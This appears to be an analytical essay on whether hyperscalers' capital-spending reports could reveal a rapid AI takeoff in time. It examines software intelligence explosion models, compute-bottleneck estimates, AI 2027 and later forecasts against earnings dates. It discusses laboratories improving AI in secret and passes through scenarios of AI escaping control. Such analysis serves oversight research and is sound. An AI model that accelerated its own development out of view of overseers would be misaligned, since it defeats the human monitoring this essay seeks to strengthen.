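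This analyst would have found the 29% growth in the spring of 2026 hard to interpret. On its own, it looks like a doubling of the growth rate, but averaged with the previous quarter's 4%, it comes to 16% a quarter, the same as the old rate.

Smaller changes take far longer to confirm. If growth rose from 16% to 20% a quarter, which would still raise annual growth from about 80% to 107%, an analyst would need eight reports, or two years of data, to confirm the change even with only 4 percentage points of noise.

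These calculations assume that noise averages out, but several of the problems in the 2026 figures don't. The 41% annual rise in revenue per AI server amounts to 9% every quarter. Microsoft's accounting change will lower its capex permanently. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026) quotes an analyst who suspected that companies had bought early to avoid price rises, which would raise growth in one quarter and lower it in a later one. Estimates of the four companies' 2025 capex also differ. Bloomberg counted $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), while Fitzgerald's figure is $416 billion. Companies' different treatment of leases may explain much of the gap. Guidance of $650 billion implies growth of 81% from Bloomberg's figure and 56% from Fitzgerald's.

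Three to six months is a reasonable range for confirming that capex growth has doubled. Finding the cause could take longer, and an official deciding whether to act would presumably want to know it.

### Both surges came from customers

ChatGPT was public from its first day, and coding agents were products that anyone could buy. Thousands of businesses started paying for AI, cloud companies saw their orders grow, and executives could show investors the revenue that would pay for the new data centers. A laboratory that automated its own research would produce none of this unless it also sold the result. It might not even announce what it had done, in which case outsiders wouldn't know what date to measure the lag from.

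The delay could also be shorter. In early 2023, executives had to judge whether the public's interest in chatbots would last, but a company like Alphabet, which owns both a laboratory and its data centers, would know about an internal breakthrough at once and could place orders the same week.

But a single laboratory's orders are small compared with the industry's. Anthropic's compute bill was about $9.8 billion in the summer of 2026. If 60% of that went to research, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, doubling its research compute would cost about $6 billion a quarter in rent. At Amodei's figure of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would rent roughly two gigawatts of new capacity, which would cost about $75 billion to build according to Epoch AI's cost model. Spread over a year, that would add $19 billion, or 9%, to the big four's quarterly capex. This is slightly less than the 10 percentage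 points by which quarterly growth already varies.

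## A takeoff driven by software alone, on fixed hardware

A laboratory that automates its research might not need any new data center capacity. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress using only the chips a company already has, by finding better architectures, training methods and data. They call this a software intelligence explosion. They think that if one happened, the first AI that can do all AI research could create dramatically more advanced AI within months.

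They also point out that most AI governance proposals focus on hardware, and that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures outdated for the leading developers. Capital spending data has the same weakness, and it tracks hardware less directly than a chip count would.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modeled how fast such an explosion could go, in the August 2025 paper from Forethought.

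### The feedback loop

The model starts on the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, all as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, so research labor rises 900-fold. The company's compute stays constant from then on.

"Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more compute. An improvement doubles software if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips would. Better software therefore amounts to more research labor, which produces better software. This loop weakens because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

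In symbols, with labor proportional to software,

growth rate of software ∝ labor^(λα) × experimental compute^(λ(1−α)) × software^(−β)

The median assumptions are α = 0.5 for the importance of labor relative to experiments, λ = 0.6 for duplicated work and β = 0.25 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Two combinations of these determine how the pace changes:

- *p* = λα = 0.3 measures how much faster progress gets when parallel labor doubles.
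- *r* = λα/β = 1.2 is the return to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling of software then sets the length of the next one:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At the median values, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. Each would take 11% less time if *r* were 2.4 and 15% more if *r* were 0.6.

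Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. The first doubling under automation would take those three months divided by the initial speed-up, so an eightfold speed-up means a first doubling in about 11 days.

Software can't improve forever, so the model puts a ceiling on it, 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. Every doubling lowers *r* by a fixed amount, and *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. On the median assumptions, progress therefore accelerates for a while and then slows down.

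### Where the inputs come from

Multiplying research labor by 900 doesn't make progress 900 times as fast, partly because experiments still need chips. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total effect | 10 times |
| Asking about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
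| Asking researchers how much less compute would slow them down | 21 times |
| A simple economic model | 15 times |
| AI 2027's analysis | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 times for a superhuman researcher |

They settled on a lower range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would probably have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the return to research is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They doubled that figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because some algorithms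 only work on bigger hardware, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030. A slightly larger cut at any of the last three steps would have put the median below 1, so it is hard to be very confident that progress would accelerate.

The upper limit on efficiency gains is even more speculative. They estimate that AI training could become 100 to 1 million times more efficient before it matched human learning, and could then improve by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion.

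### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs at random many times and counted how often a run contained a short burst of progress.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year or less | Within four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here means overall AI progress, of which the model attributes half to compute and half to software. With compute fixed, software has to do all the work, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. At a constant eightfold speed,

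6 years / 8 = 9 months

If the pace changes by the rule above and every input is at its middle value, the same progress takes a little over seven months.

At a constant speed, three years of progress fits into one year if the initial speed-up is at least 6, and into four months if it is at least 18. About 60% of the draws for the initial speed-up are above 6, but only about 21% are above 18. Whether progress accelerates after automation therefore hardly affects the one-year result but strongly affects the four-month result.

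Another version of the model lets AI's contribution build up over five years while compute grows about 4,000-fold. It gives a 59% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 48% chance of the same progress in four months. Compute grows along a path fixed in advance, so this version can't show how a company would change its orders either.

The exact percentages don't deserve much trust, as Davidson and Houlden say themselves. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

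### Two runs on the earnings calendar

The table shows how many of the hyperscalers' quarterly reports would come out during a run of each length in 2027. The reports are due around the 28th of January, April, July and October.

| Start of the run | Reports in a four-month run | Reports in a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 2, one of them only about 2026 | 3, one of them only about 2026 |
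| February 1 | 1 | 3 |
| March 1 | 1, with one month of the run in it | 3 |

Even these counts are generous, because extra servers would take about three months to arrive. In a four-month run that starts on February 1, the only report comes out in late April and covers spending up to the end of March. The extra servers would start to arrive in May and first appear in the accounts in late July, two months after the run ended.

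A nine-month run from the same date would end on October 31. The July report would include two months of higher spending. The October report would come out three days before the run ended and would be the first to cover a full quarter of higher spending. An analyst who needed two or three such reports to be sure would have to wait until January or April 2028.

Executives could raise their guidance sooner, in late April in both cases. That would give about five weeks' warning before the end of the four-month run and six months' warning before the end of the nine-month run, if someone worked out why the company was spending more.

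### Why spending might rise

Davidson and Houlden assume constant compute to test how far software could go on its own. They are not forecasting what companies would buy, so their model can't show whether capital spending would rise during an explosion. Eth and Davidson expect that hardware would keep growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also holds compute fixed, but on the grounds that it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over such a short period.

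The model does imply a strong reason to buy chips. Doubling experimental compute makes software progress 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as fast. That would add about a quarter of a year of software progress per year before automation, and almost two years once progress is eight times as fast. More chips would also let the company run more AI researchers. A company that understood its position would probably pay far more for a chip than it does today.

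It might also have more money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. They consider it obvious that this already happens inside AI companies. Investors could speed up this loop, because laboratories' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. Still, Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

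There is some historical evidence that better software leads to more spending. The big four's capex has kept growing quickly since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models cheaply, although better algorithms are only one possible cause. Many people predicted after DeepSeek's success that demand for AI chips would fall, but Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argued the opposite, and so far its argument looks right.

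### Why it might not

Secrecy is one obstacle to detecting such a takeoff. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest that if laboratories concentrated on automating research instead of selling products, AI progress might accelerate before most of the world knew about it. A laboratory that wanted to stay quiet might also avoid sudden large orders, which could alert competitors.

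Revenue might not rise much either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help AI improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which customers pay for. AI could get much better at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at messier work. Algorithms would then improve faster without faster growth in the income that pays for new data centers. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all tasks.

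Amazon's cloud capacity is nearly sold out through 2027, so the chips may not be available either. Owners could instead move chips from serving customers to research, which would leave capex unchanged. A similar shift is already under way within research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

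Finally, new hardware would arrive late relative to software progress. If software doubles every 11 days, it doubles eight times, or improves 256-fold, in the three months before the first new servers are running. The servers would still be worth having, but they would no longer be the obvious priority.

A nine-month run would probably raise orders, prices and perhaps guidance, but have little effect on capex until it was nearly over. A four-month run might not change any published spending figure in time.

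### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

All of this assumes that software can improve quickly on fixed hardware. The main objection is that researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of chips. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects the idea mostly because of bottlenecks in experimental compute and real-world data.

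Economists express this disagreement as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra labor is useless without extra compute. Above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. The table shows how much research effort would grow if labor rose 900-fold, compute stayed fixed and the two had equal weight. It ignores duplicated work, which would reduce the larger figures.

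| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 (assumed by Davidson and Houlden) | 30 times |
| 2.58 | About 300 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could no more than double research effort.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software explosion. It replies that the economic estimates behind the objection come from other fields, and that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research. Eth and Davidson add that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them.

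That last argument works only if small experiments are good enough. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current model, a better algorithm doesn't let them run more tests. It makes the tests more efficient, but it also improves the best model just as much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this assumption in the second of its two estimates.

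Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labor and compute replace each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the best models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion would be plausible only on the first estimate.

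Both estimates are uncertain. They rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the second estimate, that amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. This leaves very little for relative prices to explain, so the result near zero may come partly from the assumption. The two estimates aren't equally good evidence for their respective sides, but the first has a problem too. If it described research correctly, allowing for model size shouldn't have changed it.

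### What past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. This suggests that a laboratory with fixed hardware would still have plenty to discover. But the paper doesn't weight the innovations by importance, and among those that used significant resources, the amount needed has doubled every year.

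Much of what looks like steady progress in software may have come from growing hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that two changes could account for most of the measured progress in algorithms from 2017 to 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger, and the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year.

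Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme version with a formula in which capability depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T*:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but a milder limit would still slow a software explosion considerably.

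Ho and Whitfill make a simpler correction. They guess that laboratories spend about two thirds of their research money on compute, and infer that labor accounts for only a third of research output. If compute stops growing, the return to research falls to a third of its estimated value, which puts all of their estimates below 1, the level above which progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden cut their own estimate by only a quarter for the same problem, from 4 to 3. The size of the correction can therefore determine whether progress is predicted to speed up or fizzle out.

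### Newer evidence

AI may also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on designing experiments and interpreting the results, while a separate coding agent ran everything on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. It compared the models with the best attempt at each of eight tasks by 24 human experts working under the same rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this human baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

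If that carried over to a whole laboratory, better judgment would speed up research as much as a rapidly growing stock of chips, without showing up in capex. The effect might well be smaller, because the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and because saving time on one chip is different from having thousands of chips for parallel experiments. The models' final scores, ignoring how much compute they used, have also doubled only about every 15 months. But when Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability that improving research judgment alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%.

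Tadepalli splits the feedback loop into two conditions. AI has to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and raise the research done per chip by enough. The first condition looks easily met. The second is borderline, because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. That share is not meant as a probability and is probably too high, since the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and omits any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

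Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. On their assumptions, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI over a period in which its models improved by 16 points, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

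or 9% per point. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the loop was below the threshold in September 2026, although it was getting stronger.

The threshold is uncertain because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, while one of the cited estimates is tenfold. With that figure and all else equal, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass it. Tadepalli's simulations also depend more on the speed of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Laboratories could measure that speed much better than outsiders can.

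### What a bottleneck would do to the spending figures

If labor can't replace experimental compute, a takeoff takes longer and needs more hardware. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, full automation would at most double the pace of software progress. Three years' worth of overall progress on fixed hardware would then take about three years instead of nine months, and the hyperscalers would publish about 12 quarterly reports in that time. The laboratory would also have a strong reason to order more chips, because it couldn't go much faster without them.

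Spending data would therefore be most useful in the slower scenario. In the faster one, observers couldn't tell from flat spending whether a laboratory had made no breakthrough or was improving rapidly on its existing servers, before new ones could arrive.

A surge in orders would also be ambiguous. A laboratory might improve its software quickly for a few months using small experiments, run out of ideas it could test that way, and only then start buying chips on a large scale. Outsiders would see orders rise just as progress was slowing, and could easily mistake the increase for the start of the takeoff.

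## AI 2027 and its successor forecasts set against the earnings calendar

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known description of a fast takeoff. It gives a month for each step, so we can compare its dates directly with the companies' reporting dates. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

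### What OpenBrain has already built

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion by late 2025 on data centers with 2 gigawatts of power, and it expects to at least double that capacity during 2026. The new sites will let it train a model with ten times the computation used for its latest one.

The takeoff itself doesn't depend on further building. The scenario's takeoff dates come from a model in which compute stops growing, as the AI Futures Project later pointed out. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, its best programmer, and 25% for experiments. It could run a million copies by reassigning another 18% of its compute, without buying anything.

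### Month by month

For the table, suppose OpenBrain gets its servers from companies that report earnings on the same calendar as the hyperscalers. Agent-3 arrives on March 15, 2027, and OpenBrain immediately orders as many servers as it can. They take three months to arrive, about the fastest possible with finished buildings and available chips. From October, the dates follow the scenario's "race" ending, in which nobody slows down.

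| Month | Inside OpenBrain | Newest quarter published | What is new in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | October–December 2026 | Spending planned before the takeoff |
| February | Officials get a briefing; China steals Agent-2 | Same | Nothing |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder, quadruples the pace | Same | Nothing |
| April | Staff try to align Agent-3 | January–March (late April) | **Guidance and commitments could include the new orders** |
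| May | The president's advisers agree that AGI is probably close | Same | Nothing |
| June | Progress is 10 times as fast as without AI | Same | Nothing |
| July | A cheaper version of Agent-3 goes on sale | April–June (late July) | **Capex with two weeks of extra servers** |
| August | The US and China prepare for a confrontation | Same | Nothing |
| September | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, raises the pace to 50 times | Same | Nothing |
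| October | A whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4 | July–September (late October) | First full quarter of extra servers |
| November | Agent-4 designs its successor | Same | Nothing |
| December | Superintelligence | Same | Nothing |
| January 2028 | The takeoff is over | October–December (late January) | Second full quarter |

The first report that could show a change caused by the takeoff comes out in late April, six weeks after Agent-3, with eight months to go. The change would be easy to miss, because the commitments would include only the orders from the second half of March.

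The July report is the first that could show a change in capex, and by then almost half of the takeoff's calendar time has passed. At the scenario's speeds, OpenBrain would have made nearly two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress since mid-March. But the change in capex would be tiny. A laboratory of Anthropic's size that doubled its research compute might add 9% to the big four's quarterly capex. If the extra spending covered only two weeks of a 13-week quarter, it would add about 1.5%, while quarterly growth normally varies by 10 percentage points. OpenBrain is probably bigger than Anthropic was in 2026, but it would have to be several times bigger for its extra spending to stand out.

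The October report covers a full quarter of extra servers. By then OpenBrain has made more than 11 years of progress at the ordinary pace, and newspaper readers already know about Agent-4 from the whistleblower. An analyst who needs two or three such reports has to wait until January or April 2028.

Public sales wouldn't give much warning through capex data either. In AI 2027, customers can buy the cheaper version of Agent-3 from July 2027. The demand surges after ChatGPT and coding agents took at least eight months to show up in reported capex, and a similar lag would run to March 2028 or later.

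In the AI 2027 scenario, spending data would be more useful to the British than to the White House, which already has better information. Senior US officials learn about Agent-2 directly in February, before the takeoff starts, and the president decides against major action. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had only promised to show it models before releasing them to the public.

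If the events of 2027 went five times faster, the takeoff would last about two months and might fit between two earnings seasons. If they went five times slower, it would last four years, and each hyperscaler would publish about 16 quarterly reports.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages:

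- AI first becomes an automated coder, able to replace a company's whole coding staff. The model dates this by extrapolating how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a human.
- AI then catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It is now a superhuman AI researcher and can do all AI research.
- Finally, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. On the way it becomes what the project calls top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

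Unlike the older calculations, this model lets compute keep growing. In some simulations, self-improvement fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more chips. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, research taste alone wouldn't sustain an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the older model.

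Lifland then adjusted the results by judgment, mainly because AI might also automate the production of hardware.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, has a median of about two years. He also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

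### A fast, a median and a slow run

To repeat the calendar test, suppose the automated coder arrives on July 1, 2027, and extra servers start arriving on October 1. Companies would report the first full quarter of higher capex in late January 2028, seven months into the takeoff, and the third such quarter in late July 2028, 13 months into it.

| Run | Superintelligence | Time left after the first report | Time left after the third |
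|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 6 months | End of 2027 | None (a month late) | None (7 months late) |
| Median, 2 years | Mid-2029 | 17 months | 11 months |
| Slow, 5 years | Mid-2032 | 53 months | 47 months |

By Lifland's December odds, the takeoff had at least a 30% chance of ending before the third report. That chance may be higher if the automated coder arrives in 2027, because early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated in the model. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% sped up more than the older model's median case. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation is real. He thought a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

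### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, presents Thomas Kwa's alternative with eight. Kwa objected to how much the larger model depends on a single number, which sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. Changing that number could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that task length is too poorly defined to settle the number, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up real work would narrow the range.

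In his model,

rate of change of software ∝ (human labor / (1 − *f*))^α × compute^ζ × software^(1−β)

where *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans concentrate on the rest, so at *f* = 50% their labor counts double, and at 99% it counts a hundredfold. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and it never reaches 100%. That is deliberately cautious, as is the assumption that one task can't substitute for another. The median simulation still passes 99% in 2032.

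Kwa's inputs also show how gradual this could be. He assumed *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 such increases in succession. With software improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years if nothing sped up. Automation would shorten that, but analysts would probably still see several annual budgets and many quarterly reports.

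Kwa's model is only partly comparable with the AI Futures Model. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and Kwa regards it as a forecast of when AI automates research, not of what happens afterward. If superhuman taste made research vastly more efficient, the takeoff could be faster than his curves suggest.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The first revision of the year pointed to a slower takeoff than the scenario's. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029, leaving five months to act after three reports of higher capex. Leaving aside any help from automation, they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the takeoff further.

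That 65% was an average of very different numbers. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's measured speedup of research was only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data center construction accounted for most of the 65%. Anyone tracking the scenario by construction would have thought the takeoff was closer than the research evidence suggested.

The later updates mostly brought the dates forward.

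| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in mid-2032 | No forecast yet |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | No forecast yet |
| August 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI by early 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April | 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
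| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Same | Same |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's August date is a median that a reader mentions in a comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July between these updates, presents a new scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In that scenario, the US and Chinese governments step in to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030.

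The August update came close to what Kwa had asked for. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of dating the automated coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on the leading developer's revenue. Kokotajlo's version of the first is easy to check. He estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so

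log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the answer would be November 2027.

The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the time a company needs to train a model with a better algorithm before benefiting from it, which the earlier version had ignored. Brendan Halstead also gave a 25% chance to hidden bottlenecks that would stretch the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months. He shortened some of the slowest runs, because AI might speed up chip production. The model's assumptions about future compute dated from December, and he said he had since become more optimistic about AI capex. Spending data can therefore change a forecast of when a takeoff will start, even if the data come too late to confirm that one is under way.

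### The November update

The largest change took less than three months. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

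They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The last column shows the number of hyperscaler earnings seasons between early December 2026 and each date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Earnings seasons before then |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | 1 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | 2 or 3 |
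| Extending the speedup per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 | 2 to 4 |
| Extending Anthropic's own automation figures | Late 2027 | 3 or 4 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | 6 |

The February date moves later if the model also has to match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. These estimates all rely heavily on one METR report about one company.

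Spending figures showed little sign of this. Between late April and late October, the midpoint of the big four's capex guidance for 2026 rose by about 3%, or 5% after correcting for Microsoft's accounting change. Their reported capex jumped, but its annual growth stayed close to the earlier trend. If AI's contribution to research rose from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in those months, an outsider would have needed METR's access to Anthropic to find out.

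### Whether the clock has started

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI can do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

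In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents working alone completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Agents that fail at more than half of such short tasks are a long way from replacing the research staff, though they presumably succeed more often with a human's help.

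Even so, the odds of success rose nearly threefold in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would complete 90% of these tasks in about February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target. That extrapolates from two data points, and a researcher's hardest problems take far longer than four hours. Tests may not settle the matter either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that these abilities are getting harder to measure, in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

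Davidson and Houlden start the takeoff when AI can do all AI research, and by that definition it hasn't begun at OpenAI. If it starts when AI can do a fifth of research tasks, it has probably begun there. If it starts when AI noticeably speeds up progress, METR's estimate suggests that it began at Anthropic in 2026, in which case the results published in October already cover part of it.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000. This use needn't raise capital spending by OpenAI's suppliers if the agents run on chips OpenAI already rents.

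## Takeoffs lasting several years and driven partly by hardware

Some researchers expect an AI takeoff to last years, mostly because they think AI will need much more hardware along the way. Purchases of that hardware should show up in capital spending data.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed the best-known criterion for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Such a takeoff would still be an economic upheaval, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent average of 3%.

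He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build AI a bit weaker than AGI first, and this weaker AI would already transform the economy. He expected the gap between AI that could bring 50% growth and AI that could bring 100% to last years, rather than months or decades.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The table shows this example year by year, with human output held at 1.

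| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

World output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and any growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Someone watching only world output would notice little before year 3, but AI output grows ninefold between years 1 and 3. Unless better software accounted for most of that growth, companies would have to buy many more chips, so spending data would probably show the change before GDP did.

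In September 2021 Christiano defended his view in an online debate with Yudkowsky. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes that view as a continuous rise in both investment and capabilities. Christiano has also put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years, at about 30%. Critics object that output is the wrong criterion, because humanity could lose control of AI before output accelerates. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years also doubt that weaker AI will have time to spread through the economy.

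### Distance and speed in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It divides the extra effective compute needed to get from the first to the second by how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows. Davidson's best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

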